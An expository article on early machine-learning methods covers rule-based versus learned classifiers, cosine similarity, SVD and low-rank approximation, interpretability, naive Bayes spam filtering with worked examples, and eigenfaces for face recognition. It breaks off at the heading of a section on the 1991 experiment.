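# Early statistical learning methods and the move from interpretable to opaque models

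## What changed when programs learned from examples instead of following written rules?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples. In the older approach, a person worked out how to do a job, such as sorting documents or recognising faces, and wrote down the steps for the computer. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, researchers found that some fairly simple statistical methods could do such jobs well with far fewer hand-written steps. Four of these methods became especially well known.

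The oldest of these methods is the naive Bayes classifier, which assigns a text to a category by combining the evidence from each of its words. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* traces probabilistic text classification back to work by M. E. Maron in 1961, though most people first encountered the method decades later in junk e-mail filters. Latent semantic analysis, which can match texts on the same subject even when they share no words, dates from the late 1980s, and its standard paper appeared in 1990. Eigenfaces, which describe a photograph of a face as a mixture of a few standard images, followed in 1991. Low-rank matrix factorisation, which predicts how someone would rate a film they have not rated, became famous during the Netflix Prize, a contest Netflix ran from 2006 to 2009.

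### Written rules and fitted numbers

In *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail*, Cohen gives a set of rules for sorting calls for papers (invitations to submit work to a conference) into a separate folder from a researcher's other e-mail. A message goes in the calls-for-papers folder if its subject line contains "cfp" and either "95" or "1995", or if its body contains both "call" and "papers". Anyone can read these rules and work out where a given message will go, but as Cohen points out, somebody will have to change "95" to "96".

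A rule-based system makes decisions using conditions that people wrote by hand. One large example was Construe, which Carnegie Group built for Reuters to sort news stories. In the sample rule that Sebastiani prints, a story belongs under wheat if it contains "wheat" with "farm", "commodity" or "tonnes"; "bushels" with "export"; or "wheat" and "winter" without "soft". A reader can apply the last condition correctly without knowing why it is there.

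Rules like these take a lot of work to maintain. A programmer and a subject expert have to write them together, both must come back whenever the categories change, and a new subject means starting again with a new expert. Sebastiani describes this as a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck." In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues add that logical rules usually return a yes or no with no degree of confidence. A junk filter needs one because throwing away a real letter is much worse than letting an advertisement through.

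A learned model, meaning a program whose numbers come from fitting them to examples, can do the same filing job. The researcher has already filed six messages by hand, and the program looks for only three words to keep the arithmetic simple. A 1 means the word is present.

| Message | papers | deadline | lunch | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | calls |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | calls |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | calls |
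| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | other |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | other |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | other |

The columns for the calls add up to 3, 2, 0, and those for the other messages add up to 1, 1, 3. Subtracting the second set from the first gives +2 for "papers", +1 for "deadline" and −3 for "lunch". To file a new message, the program adds the numbers for the words it contains and picks the calls folder if the total is above zero. A message with "papers" and "deadline" scores 3 and goes in the folder, while one with "papers" and "lunch" scores −1 and does not. Nobody chose the negative number for "lunch"; it came from how the example messages had been filed. This is a simplified form of a method that Cohen tested against rules. His version also gave rarer words more weight and set the cut-off wherever it produced the fewest errors on the examples.

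Each word column in the table is a feature, a measured property of the input. In a photograph, a feature might be the brightness of one pixel. The numbers +2, +1 and −3 are parameters, the values set by fitting. The six filed messages are the training data. When the mail changes, the researcher files some recent messages and repeats the calculation.

Someone still has to supply the filed messages. Sebastiani argues that this is nearly always easier than writing rules, since people can point to instances of a concept more easily than they can describe it in words. That seems right for wheat stories, where an expert can recognize one at a glance but would struggle to list all the conditions.

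People also went on choosing the features, while the programs learned how much weight to give each one. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers by playing against itself. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, explains that Samuel made up the features himself, such as how many pieces each side had left, and the program found only their weights. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat him. Forty years later, the junk filter built by Sahami and colleagues could use ordinary words, about 35 hand-picked phrases such as "FREE!", and about 20 other properties, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu. Most of those other properties came from one short brainstorming meeting. A selection step then kept the 500 most informative features.

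A learned model can also consist of rules instead of weights. Cohen's main interest was RIPPER, a program that finds keyword rules by itself. It adds conditions to a rule one at a time until the rule no longer catches any message from the wrong folder, then starts on the next rule. He wanted rules because he expected users to understand and edit them, even though a program had written them.

### Test data and benchmarks

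The three-number filter puts all six of its training messages in the right folder. This is weak evidence that it will work on new mail, because those same messages set the numbers. Researchers therefore hold back test data, examples that play no part in the fitting, and count errors on those. Sebastiani warns that if a test document influences the classifier in any way, the score will probably be unrealistically good. Tuning a setting by trial and error requires a third portion of the data, the validation set. Sahami and colleagues split their mail by date, with 1,538 earlier messages for training and 251 later ones for testing. This is close to real use, since a mail filter always handles messages that arrive after its training.

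Tom Dietterich, who attended the first machine-learning workshop in 1980 with about thirty others, told Mitchell that researchers then "didn't really have a set idea of a separate test set". They believed that each problem had a right answer, a particular logical expression, and they judged a program by whether it produced that expression. They counted a different expression as a failure even if it fitted the examples equally well.

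A benchmark is a shared task with fixed test data and a fixed way of scoring, so that different groups can compare their methods. When groups use private test data instead, a score of 90% on one group's news stories and 85% on another's may mean only that the first set was easier. This possibility casts doubt on many claims that learning beat written rules. A collection of Reuters stories became a benchmark for text, and much later ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, became one for images. Benchmarks also affect which methods people work on.

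The "right answers" in a benchmark are human judgements, so a perfect score means perfect agreement with whoever did the labelling. Another person might label the same text differently. Sebastiani's example is a news story about Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie, which could go under politics, jazz, both or neither. Experts disagree over such cases fairly often.

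### Vectors and cosine similarity

A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order. With the three words above, a message that contains "papers" and "deadline" is the vector (1, 1, 0), and the filter's parameters form another vector, (2, 1, −3). Much of machine learning, old and new, consists of dot products. The dot product of two vectors is the number you get by multiplying the entries in the same position and adding the results. Here it is 1×2 + 1×1 + 0×(−3) = 3, which is the score the filter gave the message earlier.

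The dot product can also serve as a measure of how alike two texts are, but it favours long ones. If a short article uses the three words 2, 1 and 0 times and a longer one uses them 4, 2 and 0 times, the mix of words is identical, and yet the longer article will get twice the dot product with anything. Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert \, \lVert b\rVert}$$

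Here the length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the two articles, the dot product is 10 and the lengths are √5 and √20, which multiply to 10, so the cosine is 1. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors when they are drawn as arrows from the same point. Arrows in the same direction score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. Word counts are never negative, so the cosine of two word-count vectors always lies between 0 and 1.

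The practice of representing documents as points in a space comes from research on search engines. In *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing*, Salton, Wong and Yang used it to choose an indexing vocabulary, reasoning that retrieval works best when documents lie far apart. In the experimental Smart retrieval system, described by Salton and Buckley (1988), the search query is also a vector. The system computes the cosine between the query and every document and ranks the documents by that value, so the searcher can decide how far down the list to read.

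One weakness is that an article using only "car" and one using only "automobile" may have no words in common, and then their cosine similarity is 0.

### Low-rank approximation

Put many vectors under one another and they make a table, with a row for each document, say, and a column for each word. Tables of real data tend to repeat themselves: words that go together rise and fall together, and people who like one western often like another. Low-rank approximation exploits the repetition. It replaces a large table by the product of two much thinner ones. Take this table:

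$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&6\\2&1&3\\6&3&9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of (2, 1, 3). The top row is twice that, the middle row is the same, and the bottom row is three times that. Multiplying each number in the column (2, 1, 3) by each number in the row (2, 1, 3) rebuilds the whole table, so six numbers can replace nine. The saving grows quickly with size. For a table of a thousand rows and a thousand columns, two thousand numbers would replace a million.

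The rank of a table is the smallest number of such column-times-row products that add up to it exactly. This table has rank one. Few real tables have a low rank, but many are close to a table that does. If the 9 in the corner becomes a 10, no single product fits exactly any more. Keeping the old product leaves an error of 1 in that corner. A better fit spreads the error across the table, with a top row of about (3.82, 1.91, 6.14) and a corner of about 9.89, which reduces the sum of squared errors over all nine cells from 1 to about 0.12.

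To find the best compromise one uses the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any complete table A as a sum of column-times-row products in order of importance:

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \cdots$$

Each u is a column of length 1 and each v^T a row of length 1. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values σ are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The original table has one non-zero singular value, 14, while the altered table has two, about 14.66 and 0.34.

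Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, showed that keeping the k largest singular values and setting the others to zero gives the best possible fit of rank k, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors over all the cells. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, which for the altered table is 0.34², the 0.12 above. The solution is unique unless the last value kept and the first one dropped are equal. Textbooks often name the theorem after Eckart and Young. Stewart (1993), in *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*, calls that incorrect because Erhard Schmidt had proved the result in 1907, in work on integral equations, and Eckart and Young rediscovered it.

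Eckart and Young warned that the calculations might be too laborious to carry out. By Stewart's account, a computational method appeared in 1965, and the one that long remained standard followed in 1970. The mathematics behind eigenfaces and latent semantic analysis was therefore decades old before anyone could apply it to a table of useful size. The theorem also assumes a complete table in which every cell counts equally, so it does not apply to a table of film ratings that is mostly blank.

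Principal component analysis (PCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1933, finds the directions along which data vary most. If people are plotted as points by height and weight, the points form a long, slanted cloud, because tall people tend to be heavier. The first principal component is the direction of the cloud's long axis, and the next is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it. To get these directions from a singular value decomposition (SVD), one first centres the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries, then decomposes it. The rows v^T are the principal directions, and the squares of the singular values are proportional to the variance along each. Without centring, the leading direction may mostly reflect the cloud's position rather than its shape.

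### Three senses of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticizes researchers for calling models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguishes several of its meanings. Three of them concern how a model works. *Simulatability* means that a person can work through every step of the calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single answer.

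The three-word mail filter has all of these properties, but it is too small to be useful. If it used 50,000 words, each weight could still be read as evidence for or against a folder, but no one could do the sum in their head. Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules is not simulatable either, and may be less transparent than a compact neural network, a learned model built from layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them. The meaning of a single weight can also change with the model's other features. In one of Lipton's examples, vaccination may appear to go with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

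The SVD's training procedure is about as well understood as any in the field, because a theorem gives the solution and the conditions under which it is unique. Interpreting the solution is a separate problem, which Eckart and Young already raised. Their tables held many people's scores on a set of tests, and they wondered whether the components (later called factors) could be read as separate abilities. They proposed giving the same tests to two groups of people, decomposing the two tables separately, and checking whether the same patterns across the tests appeared. A pattern that appears in both groups is more likely to be a real ability than one that merely reduced the squared error once, though someone still has to work out which ability it is.

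Lipton treats opacity as the opposite of transparency, so the word is ambiguous in the same way. In its most useful sense, a model is opaque when it is neither simulatable nor decomposable, so that a person can inspect all its numbers and still not see why it gives the outputs it does. Opacity in this sense does not depend on secrecy, so a neural network with billions of published parameters is generally opaque, while a bank's confidential ten-line scoring formula is not. Alan Turing anticipated this possibility in 1950. In a passage quoted in Bau's *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to some extent to predict what the pupil would do.

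An opaque model can still come with explanations. Someone can list the past cases most similar to the current one, or train a second program to describe the first one's choices in words. Lipton distinguishes these after-the-fact explanations from transparency and warns that they can be plausible but misleading, as people's explanations of their own hiring decisions sometimes are.

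## How does a naive Bayes classifier decide, and why does it work when its assumption is false?

The three-word mail filter gave each word a number by subtracting one count from another. This worked, but there was no particular justification for the subtraction. A naive Bayes classifier also adds up one number per word, and it uses probability theory to calculate those numbers, so the total corresponds to a probability that the message is junk. Although these probabilities are often far too confident, the classifier's decisions are usually good. Researchers did not clearly understand why until the late 1990s.

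### From word counts to odds

Suppose someone has sorted 100 spam messages (junk e-mail) from 100 legitimate ones, and a new message arrives. The odds that it is spam are the probability that it is spam divided by the probability that it is legitimate, so odds of 4 mean a probability of 4/5. Bayes' rule gives these odds in the light of the words in the message:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{words})}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}\times\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{words}\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

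The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks at the message. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often this combination of words turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. Their product is the posterior odds.

Nobody can estimate that likelihood ratio by counting whole messages. The junk filter that Sahami and colleagues built used 500 features. If each is simply present or absent, there are 2^500 possible combinations, a number with 151 digits, and almost every new message will have a combination that no earlier message had. Naive Bayes gets around this by assuming that, within each class (spam or legitimate), the words occur independently of one another. The probability of the combination is then the product of the words' separate probabilities, and the rule becomes

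$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

Each ratio needs only two counts, one from each pile of mail.

The independence assumption applies only within each class. Across a whole mailbox, "free" and "winner" tend to appear together because both are common in spam, and the assumption allows for that. It is false if, among spam messages alone, those containing "free" are more likely than the rest to contain "winner". Such dependence is common in real mail, which is why the classifier is called "naive".

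Here are some counts for three words:

| Word | Spam messages with it (of 100) | Legitimate messages with it (of 100) | Ratio | Natural logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 60 | 10 | 6 | 1.79 |
| meeting | 5 | 25 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| winner | 20 | 1 | 20 | 3.00 |

The two piles are the same size, so the prior odds are 1. A message with all three words has posterior odds of 6 × 0.2 × 20 = 24, which is a probability of 24/25, or 0.96. If the user receives four legitimate messages for every spam, the prior odds are 1/4, and the same message has posterior odds of 6, a probability of about 0.86.

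Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each word then has a fixed weight, shown in the last column of the table, and a person can look up the weight of any word. The three weights add up to 3.18, the logarithm of 24. A positive total means spam and a negative one means legitimate.

This calculation counts only the words that are present, but a fuller version also uses the absent ones. "Meeting" is missing from 95 of the spam messages and 75 of the legitimate ones, so its absence multiplies the odds of spam by 95/75, about 1.27. The method still adds up fixed weights. It starts from a constant that counts every word as absent, then adds a weight for each word that is present, adjusted to cancel that word's contribution to the constant. This adjustment changes the weight for "meeting" from −1.61 to −1.85.

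If "invoice" appears in 8 legitimate messages and no spam, its ratio is zero, and any message containing it will be classified as legitimate, however strong the other evidence for spam. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. With 1 added for presence and 1 for absence, the estimates become 1/102 for spam and 9/102 for legitimate mail, and the ratio is 1/9. Adding 0.005 instead of 1 gives a ratio of about 1/1,600, so the choice can matter a lot for rare words. A word that has appeared in neither spam nor legitimate mail has no effect if there are equal numbers of each, because its two estimates are the same.

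### Counting the same evidence twice

If the message also contains a fourth word, "prize", which occurs in exactly the same messages as "winner", the new word adds no information and the odds should stay at 24. Naive Bayes multiplies them by 20 again and gets 480, a probability of 0.998. That probability is too high, but odds of 24 already favored spam, so the message still goes in the right folder.

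Suppose every word had an exact duplicate. All the weights would count twice, and with prior odds of 1 this would square the final odds. Odds of 24 would become 576, and odds of 1/24 would become 1/576. The classifier's decisions would stay the same, but its probabilities would be much too close to 0 or 1. Related words in real mail have a milder version of this effect, which is the main reason naive Bayes probabilities tend to be so extreme.

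Decisions get worse when the duplicated evidence favors one class more than the other. Suppose "agenda" has the same counts as "meeting" and the two are independent within each class. A message containing "meeting", "agenda" and "winner" has spam odds of 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.8, so it is slightly more likely to be legitimate. If it also contains "prize", naive Bayes multiplies by 20 again, which raises the odds to 16, and would misclassify a committee's note about who won a prize as spam.

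Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, worked out how much room there is between a wrong probability and a wrong decision. Their introductory example has two equally common classes and three features, A, B and C, where B is a copy of A. Let p be the probability of the first class given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. The correct procedure chooses the first class when q is greater than 1 − p. Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it chooses the first class when

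$$q>\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

At p = 0.6, for instance, the correct cut-off for q is 0.40 and the naive one is 0.31. The two procedures disagree on just under a tenth of possible pairs of p and q, even though B violates the independence assumption as badly as a feature can.

The title of their article refers to zero-one loss, the way of scoring that makes this possible. Zero-one loss is 1 if the classifier chooses the wrong class and 0 if it chooses the right one. Squared-error loss is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the true one. If a message has a true spam probability of 0.51 and the classifier puts it at 0.99, the squared error is large, about 0.23, but labeling the message as spam is still the best decision. Earlier researchers had assumed that because the classifier needs independence to get its probabilities right, it also needs independence to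 choose the right class.

Domingos and Pazzani also prove that naive Bayes makes the best decision in half the space of possible combinations of the true probability and the two class scores, while its probabilities are exact only along a line in that space. A coin toss would also get half the space right, because the space includes, with equal weight, all the combinations in which the scores are unrelated to the true probability. The theorem therefore establishes that naive Bayes doesn't need independence to make the best decision, but not how often it will be right on real data.

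Their results for particular kinds of problem are more useful. Naive Bayes can perfectly learn a class whose members must have all of several features, or at least one of them, even though both kinds of class violate independence. It cannot learn a class whose members have exactly one of two features, because each feature is then equally common inside and outside the class, which makes every ratio 1 and every weight zero. In a test with such a class and six irrelevant features, its accuracy was 46.1%, about what guessing would give. Combining the two relevant features into one feature with four values raised the accuracy to 100%.

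Naive Bayes can also fail on easier problems. Suppose a case belongs to a class exactly when it has at least 8 of 25 features. Equal weights and a suitable cut-off would classify every case correctly. The weights naive Bayes learns are fine, but its cut-off is too low, so it wrongly accepts cases with 6 or 7 features, even when it has trained on every possible example.

Domingos and Pazzani compared naive Bayes with three more elaborate learning programs on 28 public data sets, in areas such as medical diagnosis, credit and chess. They randomly split each set 20 times, using two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, a leading program for learning decision trees, on 19 sets and less accurate on 9. The difference was statistically significant on 20 sets, with naive Bayes ahead on 12 and C4.5 on 8. Naive Bayes had a slightly higher average accuracy,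 79.1% against 77.2%, but it was much less accurate on some sets, such as chess endgames, where it scored 88.0% and C4.5 scored 99.2%.

The two researchers measured the dependence between pairs of features in these data sets and found plenty of it. The average amount of dependence in a data set also explained only about 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes performed compared with C4.5.

I think small training sets explain the success of naive Bayes better than the theorem does. A decision tree can represent far more patterns than the sum of weights that naive Bayes uses, but with few examples it also fits more patterns that are in the sample only by chance. In a further experiment, the correct answers followed randomly generated sets of rules, which suit C4.5's decision trees much better than naive Bayes. With unlimited data, C4.5 would make no errors and naive Bayes would be wrong about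 30 to 35% of the time. Yet naive Bayes was more accurate with training sets of up to about 1,000 examples, and collections of hand-sorted examples were often that small.

### The same formula with different weights

Logistic regression is a statistical method that also gives each word a weight. It adds the weights of the words in a message to a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

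$$P(\text{spam}\mid\text{words})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a naive Bayes filter's log odds, z, into a probability. If z is 3.18, the probability is 0.96. A single logistic unit in a neural network does the same computation, so a naive Bayes filter is a one-unit neural network whose weights come from counts in the training data.

Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight from that word's counts alone, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to make the correct labels of the training messages as probable as possible. In logistic regression, if "winner" and "prize" always appear together, only the sum of their weights affects the fit. Each can then have half the weight that "winner" would have by itself, so the same evidence isn't counted twice.

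Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, showed that whether naive Bayes or logistic regression is more accurate depends on the amount of training data. They call naive Bayes generative because it models what the messages in each class look like, and logistic regression discriminative because it models only the choice between the classes. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds weights at least as good as those of naive Bayes, since it can choose from all possible weights. But naive Bayes may need much less data to get close to its own, higher error rate.

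As training examples accumulate, the chance that naive Bayes misestimates a single word's frequency by more than a fixed margin shrinks exponentially. The number of examples needed to keep the estimates for all n words within that margin therefore grows only with the logarithm of n, so going from a thousand words to a million doubles it. For logistic regression, the number needed can grow in proportion to n. Small errors in many naive Bayes weights could still add up to a wrong decision, so Ng and Jordan also require that few messages have totals close to zero. This is plausible when a good share of the words carry some information about the class.

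They tested the prediction on 15 public data sets, averaging over 1,000 random splits for each training size. Naive Bayes generally did better on small training sets, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the sets grew. They attributed the exceptions to data sets too small for the crossover to appear. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, counted six exceptions, four of them among the seven data sets with discrete features. They repeated the experiments and found a similar pattern for continuous features, but doubted that it was reliable in general. They also tried a generative method that allows for correlated features. It beat logistic regression on small training sets and roughly matched it on large ones, so some of the disadvantage of naive Bayes comes from the independence assumption rather than from being generative.

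### From subject indexing to junk mail

Researchers began using conditional probabilities to handle documents before much text was machine-readable. A 1965 survey from NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, describes work on "probabilistic indexing" by M. E. Maron and colleagues at the Ramo-Wooldridge company. They ran 40 search requests against 110 articles from *Science News Letter*. The original requests found the right article 27 times. When the computer added the index terms that were most probable given the terms already in the request, the number rose to 32.

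In *Automatic indexing*, Maron (1961) had a computer assign documents to subject categories based on clue words. In a 1963 follow-up, other researchers used a different set of categories for 405 abstracts about computers. Their formula put 44 (48.9%) of the 90 test abstracts that contained at least two clue words in the right category. With many categories to choose from, that is far better than chance, but not accurate enough to replace a librarian. Machine-readable text was also scarce and expensive at the time. E-mail removed that obstacle because the messages were already on a computer and their readers were already sorting them.

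Sahami and colleagues tested how much hand-picked features improved their 1998 junk mail filter. With words alone, 97.1% of the messages it marked as junk were junk, and it caught 94.3% of all junk. Adding the hand-picked phrases hardly changed these figures, but adding the other hand-picked features raised them to 100% and 98.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from people's knowledge of junk mail.

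Those test messages came from mail that people had kept, which leaves out the many legitimate messages that people read once and delete. The researchers therefore also trained a filter on one user's 2,593 messages from the previous year and tested it on all the mail that arrived the following week. In this small but promising test, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly marked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam". The other two were news stories about hype in the search-engine industry, and the user did not consider them important.

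The filter marked a message as junk only if its computed probability of being junk was above 99.9%. That threshold makes sense if losing a real message is 999 times as bad as letting a piece of junk through, but it relies on the probabilities being accurate. The message with true odds of 24 should reach the inbox. Counting "prize" as well raises the computed odds to 480, which is still below 999, but one more word that always accompanies "winner" would raise them to 9,600, and the filter would throw the message away. The argument from zero-one loss does not cover this error, because it concerns only the choice of the likelier class. Sahami and colleagues did not believe that the probabilities were very accurate, but they looked at the values the filter produced and judged 99.9% to be a reasonable cut-off.

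They also tried dividing the junk into pornography and everything else, expecting a closer fit. The share of junk caught fell from 94.2% to 77.0%. They attributed the drop mainly to the filter having more parameters to estimate and fewer messages of each kind of junk to learn from.

The programmer Paul Graham brought the method to a much wider public with *A Plan for Spam* (2002). His program starts from two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. It counts every token (a word or similar string of characters), including those in the headers and formatting code. It doubles the counts from legitimate mail to make false alarms less likely, which would reduce the ratio for "winner" from 20 to 10. It ignores tokens that occur too rarely and keeps each token's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. It assigns 0.4 to tokens that appear in neither collection.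 For a new message, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, combines them as if they were independent, and treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and marked no legitimate mail as spam. He set several of the numbers by trial and error and described no separate test set, so the result may overstate the filter's accuracy. It also comes from one person's mail, which was full of programming terms that rarely appeared in spam. He considered this an advantage and wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, with one button for ordinary deletion and another for deleting spam.

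Graham's probabilities are too extreme to take literally, which weakens his argument that they are better than the points that SpamAssassin, a filter built on hand-written tests, gave to suspicious features, because nobody knows what a point means. He calculated that a message containing both "sex" (0.97) and "sexy" (0.99) has a 99.97% chance of being spam, which would be right if the two words were independent within each class, but that is hard to believe. In one of his sample spams, all fifteen tokens had a probability of 0.99, and combining them gives odds of about 10^30 to 1, a figure that no collection of 8,000 messages could support. Graham noticed that few messages scored near the middle, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered.

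In an interview with Haskins, Graham said he had not invented Bayesian spam filtering, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. Programmers adopted it quickly. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a blog post from the period, mentions 27 implementations on a list that Graham kept. Mozilla added basic junk-mail classification to its mail program while developing version 1.3.

Spammers could respond by changing their wording. Graham expected retraining to deal with disguised spellings, since a deliberate misspelling is even stronger evidence of spam than the original word. Harmless words in spam were harder to deal with. One spam got through his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the name of a friend, all common in his own mail. He thought personal filters would make this difficult to do on purpose, because a spammer would not know which words each recipient's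 filter associated with legitimate mail. SpamAssassin, whose points system he had criticised, kept its hand-written tests and added a naive Bayes classifier.

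## How do eigenfaces recognise a face, and what replaced them?

A single pixel in a photograph provides very little evidence of whose face it shows, because its brightness depends on the lamp, the camera and the exact position of the head. Most early face recognition programs therefore started from measurements chosen by people, such as distances between points on the face. The eigenfaces method starts from the pixels instead. It finds a small set of standard images that can be mixed to approximate the faces in a collection, and it identifies a person by how much of each standard image is in the mixture for their face.

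Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland developed the method at MIT for Arbitron, a company that measured television audiences and wanted a set-top box that could identify who was watching. Turk (2013) recalls in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces* that the box had to recognise a family and its friends, who would mostly be facing the screen and sitting still, and to ignore the dog on the couch. It needed to give an answer only once every two seconds. He and Pentland also wanted to avoid the "black box" of neural networks, whose intermediate calculations were hard to analyse, so that they could understand and debug their program.

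### From pixels to a few weights

They took the representation from two applied mathematicians at Brown University. Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, collected 115 pictures by asking passing students to sit for them, choosing smooth-skinned white men to keep the faces similar. They lined up each face by eye, using a cross-hair on a monitor, with the vertical line down the middle of the face and the horizontal line through the pupils. They adjusted the camera so that all the faces had the same width. The faces had to match in position and size because the method compares pixels at the same position in different pictures, which makes sense only if those pixels show the same part of a face.

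Each picture had 128 × 128 pixels, so it was a vector of 16,384 numbers. Sirovich and Kirby averaged the pictures to get a mean face, subtracted it from each one, and found the principal components of what remained. Each component also has one number per pixel, so a computer can display it as a picture. With about 40 components, they could rebuild a face, cropped to the eyes and nose, to within about 3%. They then used 40 components to rebuild the faces of three people who were not in the collection. The error was 7.8% for one, photographed in deliberately poor light, and 3.9% and 2.4% for two women, although the components came only from men. This was a very small test, but the result suggests that the components described more than just the students in the collection.

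In *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, Turk and Pentland (1991) took up the problem of identifying people, which Sirovich and Kirby had not tried to do. They reasoned that if a few dozen weights are enough to rebuild a face, even fewer might be enough to tell people apart. They called the components eigenfaces, after eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a vector that stays on the same line when multiplied by a given table of numbers, though its length may change.

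Four-pixel photographs are enough to illustrate the whole procedure. The first two pixels show the top of the face, and the last two show the bottom. The example has one photograph of each of three people, and their mean face is (100, 100, 100, 100).

| Person | Pixels | After subtracting the mean | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 115, 115, 105, 105 | 15, 15, 5, 5 | 20, 10 |
| Bea | 95, 95, 85, 85 | −5, −5, −15, −15 | −20, 10 |
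| Cat | 90, 90, 110, 110 | −10, −10, 10, 10 | 0, −20 |

The eigenfaces here are (½, ½, ½, ½), which brightens the whole picture, and (½, ½, −½, −½), which brightens the top and darkens the bottom. A person's weight on an eigenface is the dot product of that eigenface with the mean-subtracted photograph. Ann's weight on the brightness eigenface, for instance, is (15 + 15 + 5 + 5)/2 = 20. In symbols, if x is the photograph, m the mean face and u_k the k-th eigenface, the weight is

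$$w_k = u_k \cdot (x - m)$$

A new photograph has pixels 112, 114, 104 and 102. Subtracting the mean leaves 12, 14, 4 and 2, and the weights are 16 and 10. The straight-line distance from these weights to each person's weights is 4 for Ann, 36 for Bea and 34 for Cat, so the program identifies the face as Ann's. If even the smallest distance were above a chosen threshold, the program would label the face "unknown". For a person with several photographs, the program uses the average of the photographs' weights.

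Many pictures that look nothing like a face can have the same weights as one. A striped cushion with pixels 215, 15, 205 and 5 has weights of exactly 20 and 10, the same as Ann's. To catch such cases, Turk and Pentland rebuilt the picture from its weights and measured how far the result was from the original, which they called the distance from face space. This distance is 2 for the new photograph of Ann and 200 for the cushion. A program can also find faces in a larger scene by calculating the distance at every position and looking for low values.

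### Comparing photographs instead of pixels

The standard way to find principal components starts with a covariance table, which records how each pixel varies with every other pixel. A 256 × 256 photograph has 65,536 pixels, so the table has about 4.3 billion entries. Sirovich and Kirby used smaller pictures, but still described the calculation as "beyond the power of currently envisaged computers". Their workaround made eigenfaces practical, and Turk and Pentland also used it.

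A collection of 16 photographs can vary only in ways that are mixtures of those 16 photographs. It is therefore enough to find the mixing amounts, 16 numbers for each component, and these come from a table that compares photographs with one another instead of pixels. Each entry is the dot product of two mean-subtracted photographs. For Ann, Bea and Cat the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}500&-300&-200\\-300&500&-200\\-200&-200&400\end{pmatrix}$$

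Multiplying this table by (1, −1, 0) gives 800 times the same vector, so (1, −1, 0) is an eigenvector. Its entries are the weights for Ann, Bea and Cat. Subtracting Bea's pixels from Ann's gives (20, 20, 20, 20), and scaling that to length 1 gives the brightness eigenface. Multiplying the table by (1, 1, −2) gives 600 times that vector, so it is also an eigenvector. Adding Ann's and Bea's pixels and subtracting twice Cat's gives (30, 30, −30, −30), which is the other eigenface after scaling.

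This works for any number of pixels. Let X be a table with one mean-subtracted photograph in each column. The small table is XᵀX, and the large one is XXᵀ, apart from a constant factor. If v is an eigenvector of the small table, then

$$X^{T}X\,v=\mu v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad XX^{T}(Xv)=\mu\,(Xv)$$

so, when μ is not zero, the mixture Xv is an eigenvector of the large table, with the same μ. The shortcut involves no approximation. With 16 photographs, a table of 256 entries gives the same components as the table of 4.3 billion. There are at most 15 of them, because the photographs add up to zero once the mean is gone, which uses up one dimension.

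### The 1991 experiment

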